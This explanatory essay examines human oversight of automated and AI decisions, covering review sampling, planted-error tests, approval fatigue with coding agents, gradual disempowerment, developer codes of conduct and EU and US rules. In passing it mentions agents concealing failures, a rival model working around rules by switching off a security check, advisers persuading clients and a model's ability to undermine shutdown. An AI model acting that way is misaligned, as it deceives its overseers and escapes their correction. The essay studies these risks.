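Suppose a software system takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which are faulty, and one reviewer has eight hours to check them. If the reviewer checks every action, they have 29 seconds for each and soon get tired. Assume they catch 20 percent of the faulty actions. If they check only 100, they have almost five minutes for each. Assume they then catch 90 percent of the faulty actions they see. In both cases, assume they wrongly reject 1 percent of the sound actions they check.

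| What the reviewer examines | Faulty actions caught, of 10 | Sound actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 2 | 10 |
| A random 100 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The 100 riskiest, which contain 6 of the faulty ones | 5.4 | 1 |

The random sample catches the fewest errors, but it is much better at showing how often the system fails. Over 20 days, the careful reviewer finds about 18 faults in 2,000 actions and reports a fault rate of 0.9 percent, close to the true 1 percent. The tired reviewer finds 40 in 20,000 and reports 0.2 percent. A manager with the more accurate figure is more likely to look for the cause, and removing a cause of half the faults would prevent five a day.

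A sensible reviewer would therefore spend most of the day on risky actions and the rest on a random sample. Checking actions afterward also avoids delaying the other 900, but it doesn't help when an action is irreversible.

People don't automatically check an AI's work selectively. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were small, and the researchers did not measure which approach caught more errors.

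Managers also need to know whether reviewers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests planting known errors among the machine's outputs and giving a break or more training to reviewers who miss them. Airports already test screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the machine's own errors by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If a reviewer misses 10 percent of planted errors but 40 percent of the machine's own, the ratio is 4, and a test using only planted errors would make the reviewer seem far more reliable than they are. To measure the 40 percent, someone else has to recheck some of the cases.

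### Offering options

A machine can also present several courses of action with their likely results and leave the choice to a person. The person then has to compare the options, whereas they could approve a single recommendation without thinking about it.

Having a person choose from a machine's shortlist can reduce accuracy. Suppose the machine's first choice is right 90 percent of the time, and the right answer is among its top three 98 percent of the time. To match the machine, a person choosing from the three must pick correctly in about 92 percent of the cases where the right answer is there. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues found in a large image-labelling experiment that people did better when they had to choose from the machine's shortlist than when they could also choose something outside it.

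Giving people options is most useful when the machine can't determine which result they would prefer. A committee deciding how much to cool the planet could compare how three temperature targets would affect rainfall in every region. But whoever designs the machine also influences which options it offers and how it describes them. If all the options depend on the same false intelligence report, choosing carefully between them won't expose the error.

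An interface can also prompt people to record their own view first, or to say what evidence would change their mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends both, but acknowledges early evidence that users dislike designs that stop them relying too much on a machine. A company that chooses its features by customer satisfaction will probably remove these prompts.

### When a better machine makes a worse checker

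People have less reason to check a machine that is usually right. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that wants to find a good project. A machine finds the best one with probability $E$. A worker can search too, and is more likely to succeed if they search harder. The worker picks the project they like most, which gives the organisation a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one's value.

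If the machine has the final say, the worker's search matters only when the machine finds nothing, so the worker searches less as the machine improves. In a simple version of the model, the worker succeeds with probability $1-E$, and the organisation receives on average

$$E+\alpha(1-E)^2$$

of the value of the best project. With $\alpha=0.9$, it receives 0.90 with no machine, 0.72 with a machine that succeeds 40 percent of the time, and 0.84 with one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The machine has to succeed about 89 percent of the time before the organisation is better off than with the worker alone.

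An organisation whose machine is well below that level may therefore prefer a less reliable one, because the worker will try harder. Athey and colleagues show that when the worker has the final say, the organisation can even benefit from an "antagonistic" AI. It is biased towards choices the worker dislikes, so the worker investigates to avoid them.

These results assume a very capable worker, who in this version always finds a good project when there is no machine. The model also leaves out ways to keep people working without making the machine worse, such as rewarding them for catching errors or hiding the machine's answer until they have decided. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations "need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs. That is better advice than weakening the machine, at least for a hospital, which would struggle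 to justify choosing a worse cancer detector to its patients.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations from an AI system after being told how accurate it was.

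| Help received | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 20 seconds | |
| AI right 75% of the time | 75% | 30 seconds | 53% |
| AI right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| AI right almost always | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent about 50 percent longer on each application than those with the 85 percent AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. On a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The experiment is good evidence that people look less carefully when the AI is better, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

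In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) points out that the recruiters lowered accuracy from the AI's 85 percent to 74 percent, so the employer would have done best without them. In the last row of the table, recruiters who knew that the AI was almost never wrong still rejected 15 percent of its recommendations, and nearly all of those rejections were mistakes.

Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy explains the difference between the two middle groups. One group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. The wording may have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did.

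### Keeping skills alive

People can also lose the ability to check an AI's work. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they still did without AI.

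The doctors may have come to depend on the highlighting. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the use of AI wasn't randomized. With AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of examinations, which is also below the earlier rate, so something besides lost skill may have changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload.

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some Turkish high-school students use GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chat version later scored 17 percent lower on an exam taken without it than students who had never had access. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm.

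The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that organisations should schedule practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. If the practice is on real cases, some people lose the benefit of AI. For example, if AI raises a clinic's detection rate by 2 percentage points and doctors work without it one day in ten, the rate falls by 2 points for patients seen that day and by 0.2 points on average. Practising on recorded cases avoids this loss, and doctors can learn immediately whether they were right. The confirmation tree also provides practice, because the first person judges every case unaided.

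Nobody has shown how much practice would have helped the Polish doctors. Practice also can't make people better than they were before they started using AI. The World Economic Forum reports that the leading AI model correctly answers about 94 percent of the questions on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while experts with doctorates correctly answer about 65 percent. An expert who practises every week will still struggle to recognise the model's wrong answers.

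Before automating a job, an organisation could consider what skill would be lost. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) scores this loss from 0 to 1, based on how hard the knowledge is to write down, how hard it would be to recover and how much depends on it. The paper recommends keeping the person if the score reaches 0.70. Its example of a senior job that requires a lot of expert judgement scores 0.56, so the test would not protect that job. The researchers, who work at a bank, agreed on the weights for these factors among themselves, and another organisation could reasonably choose different ones.

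### Approving what agents do

AI agents make checking harder because they carry out many steps and may ask for permission at each. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93 percent of requests from Claude Code, its programming agent.

A 93 percent approval rate doesn't prove that the users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93 percent of the requests were sound. To check for carelessness, a company would need to plant bad requests or re-examine a sample of approvals. It could also measure how long people take, because a reviewer who spends no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones is probably not reading them. But employers might use such records to judge staff, and staff who knew this could wait before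 clicking.

Experienced users seem to move from approving each step (being "in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). Another Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. This may be a better use of their attention if they notice trouble in time.

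Poor approvals can also make later agents harder to check. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents to earn more of them. If tired people approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will produce more of those plans, whether or not they are good.

The paper recommends letting an agent work freely within set limits, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and showing people related changes as a batch. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes to a copy of a customer database and then replaces the original. Approving them one at a time, at ten seconds each, would take 33 minutes, and the reviewer could still miss that the changes together had removed every customer in one country. A reviewer who spent 15 minutes comparing the two databases before the replacement would be much more likely to notice.

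The reviewer should examine the databases, not just the agent's summary, since agents sometimes conceal failures. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't benefit from finishing quickly. These proposals draw on research about older kinds of automation, and the paper does not test them on agents.

### Matching the arrangement to the decision

The speed, frequency and reversibility of a decision rule out many ways of involving people. Here, a decision is fast if a person who had to approve it would often be too late or have only minutes to decide.

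| Speed | Frequency | Reversible? | Example | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Frequent | Yes | A satellite's routine dodge | Full automation within limits people set, with a sampled audit |
| Fast | Frequent | No | Choosing which caller gets an ambulance first | Full automation with priorities people set, thorough testing beforehand and a sampled audit |
| Fast | Rare | Yes | Halting a faulty computer network | Automatic stop, with people deciding on any restart that engineers have not tested |
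| Fast | Rare | No | Responding to a missile warning | Human approval, with independent sensors and as much extra time as possible |
| Slow | Frequent | Yes | Marking students' tests | Deferral of doubtful cases, with a random sample of the rest and a way to appeal |
| Slow | Frequent | No | Deciding whether to remove a suspicious growth | Confirmation tree, until the machine is more reliable than two people who agree |
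| Slow | Rare | Yes | Changing how a company prices insurance | A person choosing between options, followed by a staged release |
| Slow | Rare | No | Starting to cool the planet | Several people who judge separately before they discuss the options |

Ghanem also considers how serious the consequences are, how easily someone can verify the result and whether an attacker might interfere. Easy verification favours automation. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 security flaws the organisers had planted in software, and produced acceptable repairs for 68 percent of those they found. A computer can test such a repair by running the attack again, so having a person approve each one would add little.

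The risk of attack is a reason to keep more human checks, even on decisions where the system's confidence is high. A fraudster who learns that a bank's system sends only doubtful payments to human reviewers will try to design payments that the system will classify as honest with high confidence. If the bank also has reviewers check a random sample of those high-confidence payments, the fraudster can't be certain of avoiding review.

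## Can human involvement survive competition, and can law secure it?

Even the less demanding ways of involving people sacrifice some time, money or accuracy, so a company or an army that keeps people involved could lose to a rival that doesn't. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this pressure is weak where the stakes are highest. He separates tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, from strategic ones, such as planning how a country would respond to an attack. Machines will tend to take over tactical decisions because the slower side loses. Strategic decisions guide action over months or years, so their quality matters more than their speed, and people have time to think.

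Drexler adds that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can benefit from the machine's skill and still choose. A leader with little time can look through the options and make "a quick, gut choice". A strategy can also include fast responses that people approved beforehand, as American nuclear plans do. Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because handing over increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits.

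Starlink fits this description well. Its satellites steer themselves to avoid collisions, while SpaceX's staff choose the risk threshold and have agreed with NASA on whose satellites would move.

A leader who chooses by gut loses little when a machine's options have similar scores. Suppose the machine offers three plans and scores them at 100, 97 and 95. Picking one at random yields 97.3 on average, less than 3 percent below the best plan. But the leader's choice then makes little difference. Drexler's argument works best when the plans score about equally on the machine's measure but differ in something the leader cares about, such as who bears the risk, because the choice then matters more.

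### Who writes the menu

A leader can choose well only if the options presented include the right ones. If there are ten workable plans and a machine shows the leader three, chosen by a measure unrelated to the leader's values, the plan the leader would like best is among them only 30 percent of the time. A second machine independently picking three plans would raise the chance to 51 percent, but models from different companies often make similar errors.

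The way a machine presents options can also influence which one a person chooses. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely asked students to choose a magazine subscription. When the options were the web edition for \$59 or web and print together for \$125, 32 percent chose the combined subscription. When Ariely added print alone for \$125, nobody chose it, but the share choosing the combined subscription rose to 84 percent. Other researchers have had mixed results replicating such effects.

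Drexler's proposals would prevent some of this. He recommends comparing plans by the Pareto criterion, which rules out a plan if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. This would have ruled out the print-only subscription. He also argues that an adviser trained with rewards for how events turn out may learn to talk clients into the plan it favours, whereas one rewarded for how good each plan would be if the client accepted it gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing in harmful ways.

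Formal authority over a decision can do little good if the people who hold it have wrong information. The officers who nearly seized a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake could have refused at any point. As armed forces use more AI for planning and intelligence analysis, machines will prepare more of what leaders read before making strategic decisions.

### Small decisions and fast rivals

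Many tactical decisions can also combine to start a war that no government chose. Suppose armed drones from two countries meet 1,000 times a month along a disputed border, and each meeting has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fight that spreads. Over a year, the chance of at least one such fight is about 70 percent. The governments could order their drones to withdraw after the first shot, much as stock exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall. But if only one country did this, it might lose territory to the other.

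A fast rival can also leave leaders too little time to think about strategy. In the summer of 1914, Europe's armies planned to win by mobilising before their enemies did. When Russia mobilised, Germany gave it 12 hours to stop. On 1 August the Kaiser, wrongly believing that Britain would keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, told him that nobody could improvise such a deployment. The head of the army's railway section later wrote that the army could have done it.

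German leaders had approved their plan in advance, and it left them almost no choice when they wanted one. Drexler says that people should keep revising their strategies and can build flexibility into them, but a crisis may not leave time for either. He expects that events will rarely require a superhumanly fast change of strategy. This is plausible for a country whose forces can survive a first attack, but less plausible for one that could lose its weapons within minutes.

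### Handing over one decision at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people everywhere give up small decisions, each for a good reason, rather than one important decision, as Drexler's leader might. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind. Human experts need years of training, and their employers must pay taxes on their wages and follow safety rules, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. People who expect machines to take over a job also stop learning it, which leaves fewer people able to supervise the machines.

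Suppose a bank lets software decide small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. Junior loan officers then get no practice, so ten years later the bank has few experienced senior ones, and automating the large loans makes sense too. The bank makes no obvious mistake at any step, but eventually its board approves a lending policy that the software proposed and that no one on the board can judge.

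Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests largely because they needed people. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, and companies sell mostly to wage earners. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to cooperate. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

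This directly challenges Drexler. Politicians might keep all their formal powers but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Anyone checking the AI's work might need more AI to do it. Voters could demand protection, but companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Research from 2026 shows people making such handovers, but it does not show the predicted loss of influence. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approved fewer of its steps, and radiologists came to reject fewer of an AI tool's warnings. In both cases, people may have learned when to trust the AI.

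*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. This is open to doubt, since AI companies need customers, electricity and working governments, and a society in serious trouble might stop supplying them. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that there may be no visible trouble for a long time, because the economy could boom while people lost control of it. If so, good economic figures would not show whether the theory is right.

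### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control without drastic measures. They looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

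Safety is a major reason for the delay. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Kulveit and colleagues about human approval of individual actions. They write that requiring a person to review every AI decision usually removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving decisions without really checking them or a less safe competitor wins. The two groups disagree about what can replace this review. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, alarms that call a person when needed, automatic circuit breakers, tight limits on what a system can access, and designs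 that make actions reversible.

They also expect competition to reward safety. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Tesla, was still competing despite what they call an aggressive approach. Cloudflare's move to slower, staged releases after its failures also supports this view.

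Some of the essay is out of date. It describes AI's effect on real software work as apparently modest, but by September 2026 reviewers were calling one new model a fully capable engineer. This does not refute its claim about safety-critical work, where adoption still looks slow. Spanish grid operators were switching voltage equipment by hand in 2025, and in the Swedish breast-screening trial a radiologist still read every scan.

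The Chinese ship is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Slow adoption protects people when a hospital or an airline has to buy, test and certify a system before using it. But an analyst with access to a general-purpose chatbot can bring AI into a dangerous decision in an afternoon, and commanders may not know it has happened. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't claim that their reassurance applies to military uses.

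### What developers promise

Some developers say they will put human control first even if their products get less done. Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. The draft appeared on 14 September and sets limits on the behaviour of Microsoft's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The company intends it to guide development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

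THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task if it can finish it only by getting around the rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly ranks not undermining human oversight above being helpful.

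"Human control" in these documents mainly means that people can correct or stop the model, so a model could follow Microsoft's code perfectly and still take a thousand actions that nobody had looked at.

The code also binds less than it seems to. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. The code covers only the company's own models, although Microsoft also sells access to models from other developers. Nobody outside the company can enforce it, and Microsoft can rewrite it.

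Competition will also test the promise. Suppose Microsoft's model abandons 2 tasks in 100 because finishing them would break a rule, while a rival's model finishes all 100 by working around the rules. A careless customer will prefer the rival, though a careful one may not if one of the workarounds was to switch off a security check.

A test that outsiders can repeat would be more useful than a statement of values. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) provides for assessing the company's most advanced models for several dangerous abilities. One is "loss of control", the ability to undermine human control so much that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. An independent laboratory could at least check the results.

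### Making every rival pay

Law can change the competition by imposing the same requirement on everyone. Suppose two firms each spend \$2 million a year on human review. A firm that drops review takes \$3 million of business from a rival that keeps it. Without review, a firm's accidents do \$10 million of harm a year on average, but the firm pays for only \$1 million of that. The table shows how much a firm gains or loses in each case, in millions of dollars.

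| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | −2 | −5 |
| Firm drops review | +2 | −1 |

Each firm is \$4 million better off without review, whatever its rival does, so both drop it. Together they save \$4 million in review costs and cause \$20 million of harm.

If the law made each firm pay for all the harm it caused, a firm that dropped review would be \$5 million worse off than one that kept it, so both would keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor give this explanation for why earlier races to cut safety ended in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Regulators could also require review and fine firms that skip it. The expected fine would have to exceed \$4 million, so if inspectors caught 10 percent of violations, the fine would have to exceed \$40 million.

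Neither method works well for the largest disasters. A firm can't pay damages that exceed its assets, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a reckless company's bankruptcy is little comfort if the company has destroyed civilisation. National laws also don't bind foreign armies.

The example also assumes that review prevents harm. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, a law requiring review makes every firm's decisions worse and prevents competitors from dropping review and showing that the requirement was a mistake.

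Aviation shows that law can preserve human involvement despite pressure to cut costs. European rules generally require two pilots on large airliners, but manufacturers have explored letting one fly alone during cruise while the other rests. In 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency published research concluding that nobody could yet show this arrangement to be as safe as having both pilots in the cockpit. Because the rule applies to all airlines, none can undercut the others by flying with one pilot.

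### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including AI used for hiring, credit scoring and dispatching ambulances. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions,
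- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case, and
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

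Apart from that case, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, but it seems hard to reconcile with full automation. In the invented ambulance service, where dispatchers' overrides killed more people than they saved, the law would probably still require some way to override the machine. The service could reduce the harm by allowing overrides only for obvious faults, such as a wrong address.

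Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. A system already on the market by then is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. Public authorities' systems must still comply eventually.

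The European Commission proposed the delay as part of a drive to make European business more competitive, which is some evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' view that competition weakens governments' protections too. A more ordinary reason for the delay is that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €1 billion in turnover, that is €30 million. In the example of the two firms, that fine would be too small if inspectors caught only one violation in ten.

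The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

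The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who does nothing. European privacy regulators wrote in 2018 that companies cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts have taken a similar view. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Earlier that year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

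### The American rule on weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems, where competition may be fiercest. The main US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" precisely or require a person to approve each attack.

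US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 relies heavily on checks before a weapon is used. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or seek further operator input. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets on its own.

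Some weapons don't need the senior review, including human-supervised ones that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

These provisions follow Drexler's division quite closely: people decide in advance where and how a weapon may act, and the machine handles the seconds that follow. But the department wrote the directive for itself and can change it without a vote in Congress. The waiver is also available when a rival's speed creates the most pressure to use it. American and Chinese leaders have also committed to human control of nuclear launches, but no treaty requires other countries to follow a rule like 3000.09 for conventional weapons.

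### Laws that ask for what people cannot do

Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from the machine's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that they all relied on people to recognise reliably when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people usually can't do.

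Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case before the agency started using the algorithm. This is a better rule than assuming that oversight always fails, because oversight sometimes works very well. The radiologists who found blood clots the AI had missed would have passed such a test, but the physicians who read a language model's answers about skin conditions might not have.

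Laws also use "oversight" for different activities. Manheim and Homewood use *control* only for practical measures that prevent failures, taken before or while a system runs, such as a fixed dose limit on a medical pump. *Oversight* means either governing the system from above or reviewing what it has done, to find failures, repair them or discourage new ones. Appeals, liability for damage and reports of near misses are examples of oversight. Oversight can prevent a failure only if it leads to control, as when an alarm alerts an engineer who can shut the system down.

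The difference matters most for irreversible decisions. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment that it discovers the next day, so oversight may be enough. A missile launch can't be undone, but a thorough inquiry afterwards could in principle satisfy a law that required only "human oversight" of launches.

The labels also depend on where a company draws the boundary of its system. If a factory inspector rejects faulty products at the end of an automated line, the company can describe the inspector as part of the system or as outside oversight of it. Manheim and Homewood treat this as a decision for management, but want the company to state clearly what the inspector should achieve. They complain that the AI Act assumes without evidence that oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to define oversight.

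They would have companies record, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, what people do, which assumptions it depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger being able to take over. If the operator starts using the car to transport children, that safeguard is lost even though the car hasn't changed. A regulator with the written assumptions could notice this, but a form that listed only "human in the loop" would still look correct.

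### Telling real involvement from rubber-stamping

The time a reviewer spends on each case is the easiest thing to measure. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of the system. Times that short are enough for a regulator to suspect that nobody read the files, but review times are easy to fake.

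An approval rate isn't enough either, since a good machine deserves a high one. As in the earlier accuracy formula, a regulator would need two separate figures, the share of faulty outputs that reviewers reject ($r$) and the share of sound ones ($s$). The difference

$$r-s$$

is zero for someone who approves everything, and also for someone who rejects half of the outputs at random. It is above zero only if the reviewer can tell faulty outputs from sound ones to some extent.

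Inspectors could estimate $r$ by planting errors. Suppose they plant 20 and require a reviewer to catch at least six. Someone who catches half of all errors would fail about 2 percent of the time, and someone who catches a tenth would pass about 1 percent of the time. They would also need to mix in outputs they knew to be sound, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble the machine's own.

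A reviewer can be involved and still make decisions worse. The physicians who read the language model's answers were plainly not rubber-stamping them, since $r-s$ was 24 percentage points, but they were less accurate than the model alone. A regulator who wanted better decisions would therefore also have to compare results with and without the person, and account for how much harm each kind of error does.

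Inspectors could separately check whether a reviewer's rejections have any effect by sampling them and counting how often a manager reversed the rejection or the software resubmitted the same proposal. They could ask staff who had rejected many proposals whether their bonuses or promotions had suffered. They could also check whether reviewers had any information besides the machine's summary.

Regulators can't plant errors in rare decisions such as whether to go to war, and people may behave differently in an exercise. But regulators can compare the time available with the time needed. If a warning would reach a leader six minutes before the last moment to act, and officers in exercises need ten minutes to check such a warning against other evidence, the leader's approval will be a formality in a real attack. The government would have to find another four minutes, since training the leader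 harder would not help much.

People over the loop leave different evidence. A regulator could ask a satellite operator when its staff last changed the threshold at which a satellite dodges, on what evidence, and who had the power to refuse. It could also check whether the staff see the total effect of the machine's decisions or only a sample of individual ones. If nobody has changed a limit for years despite repeated near misses, the staff responsible for it have probably stopped making decisions about it.
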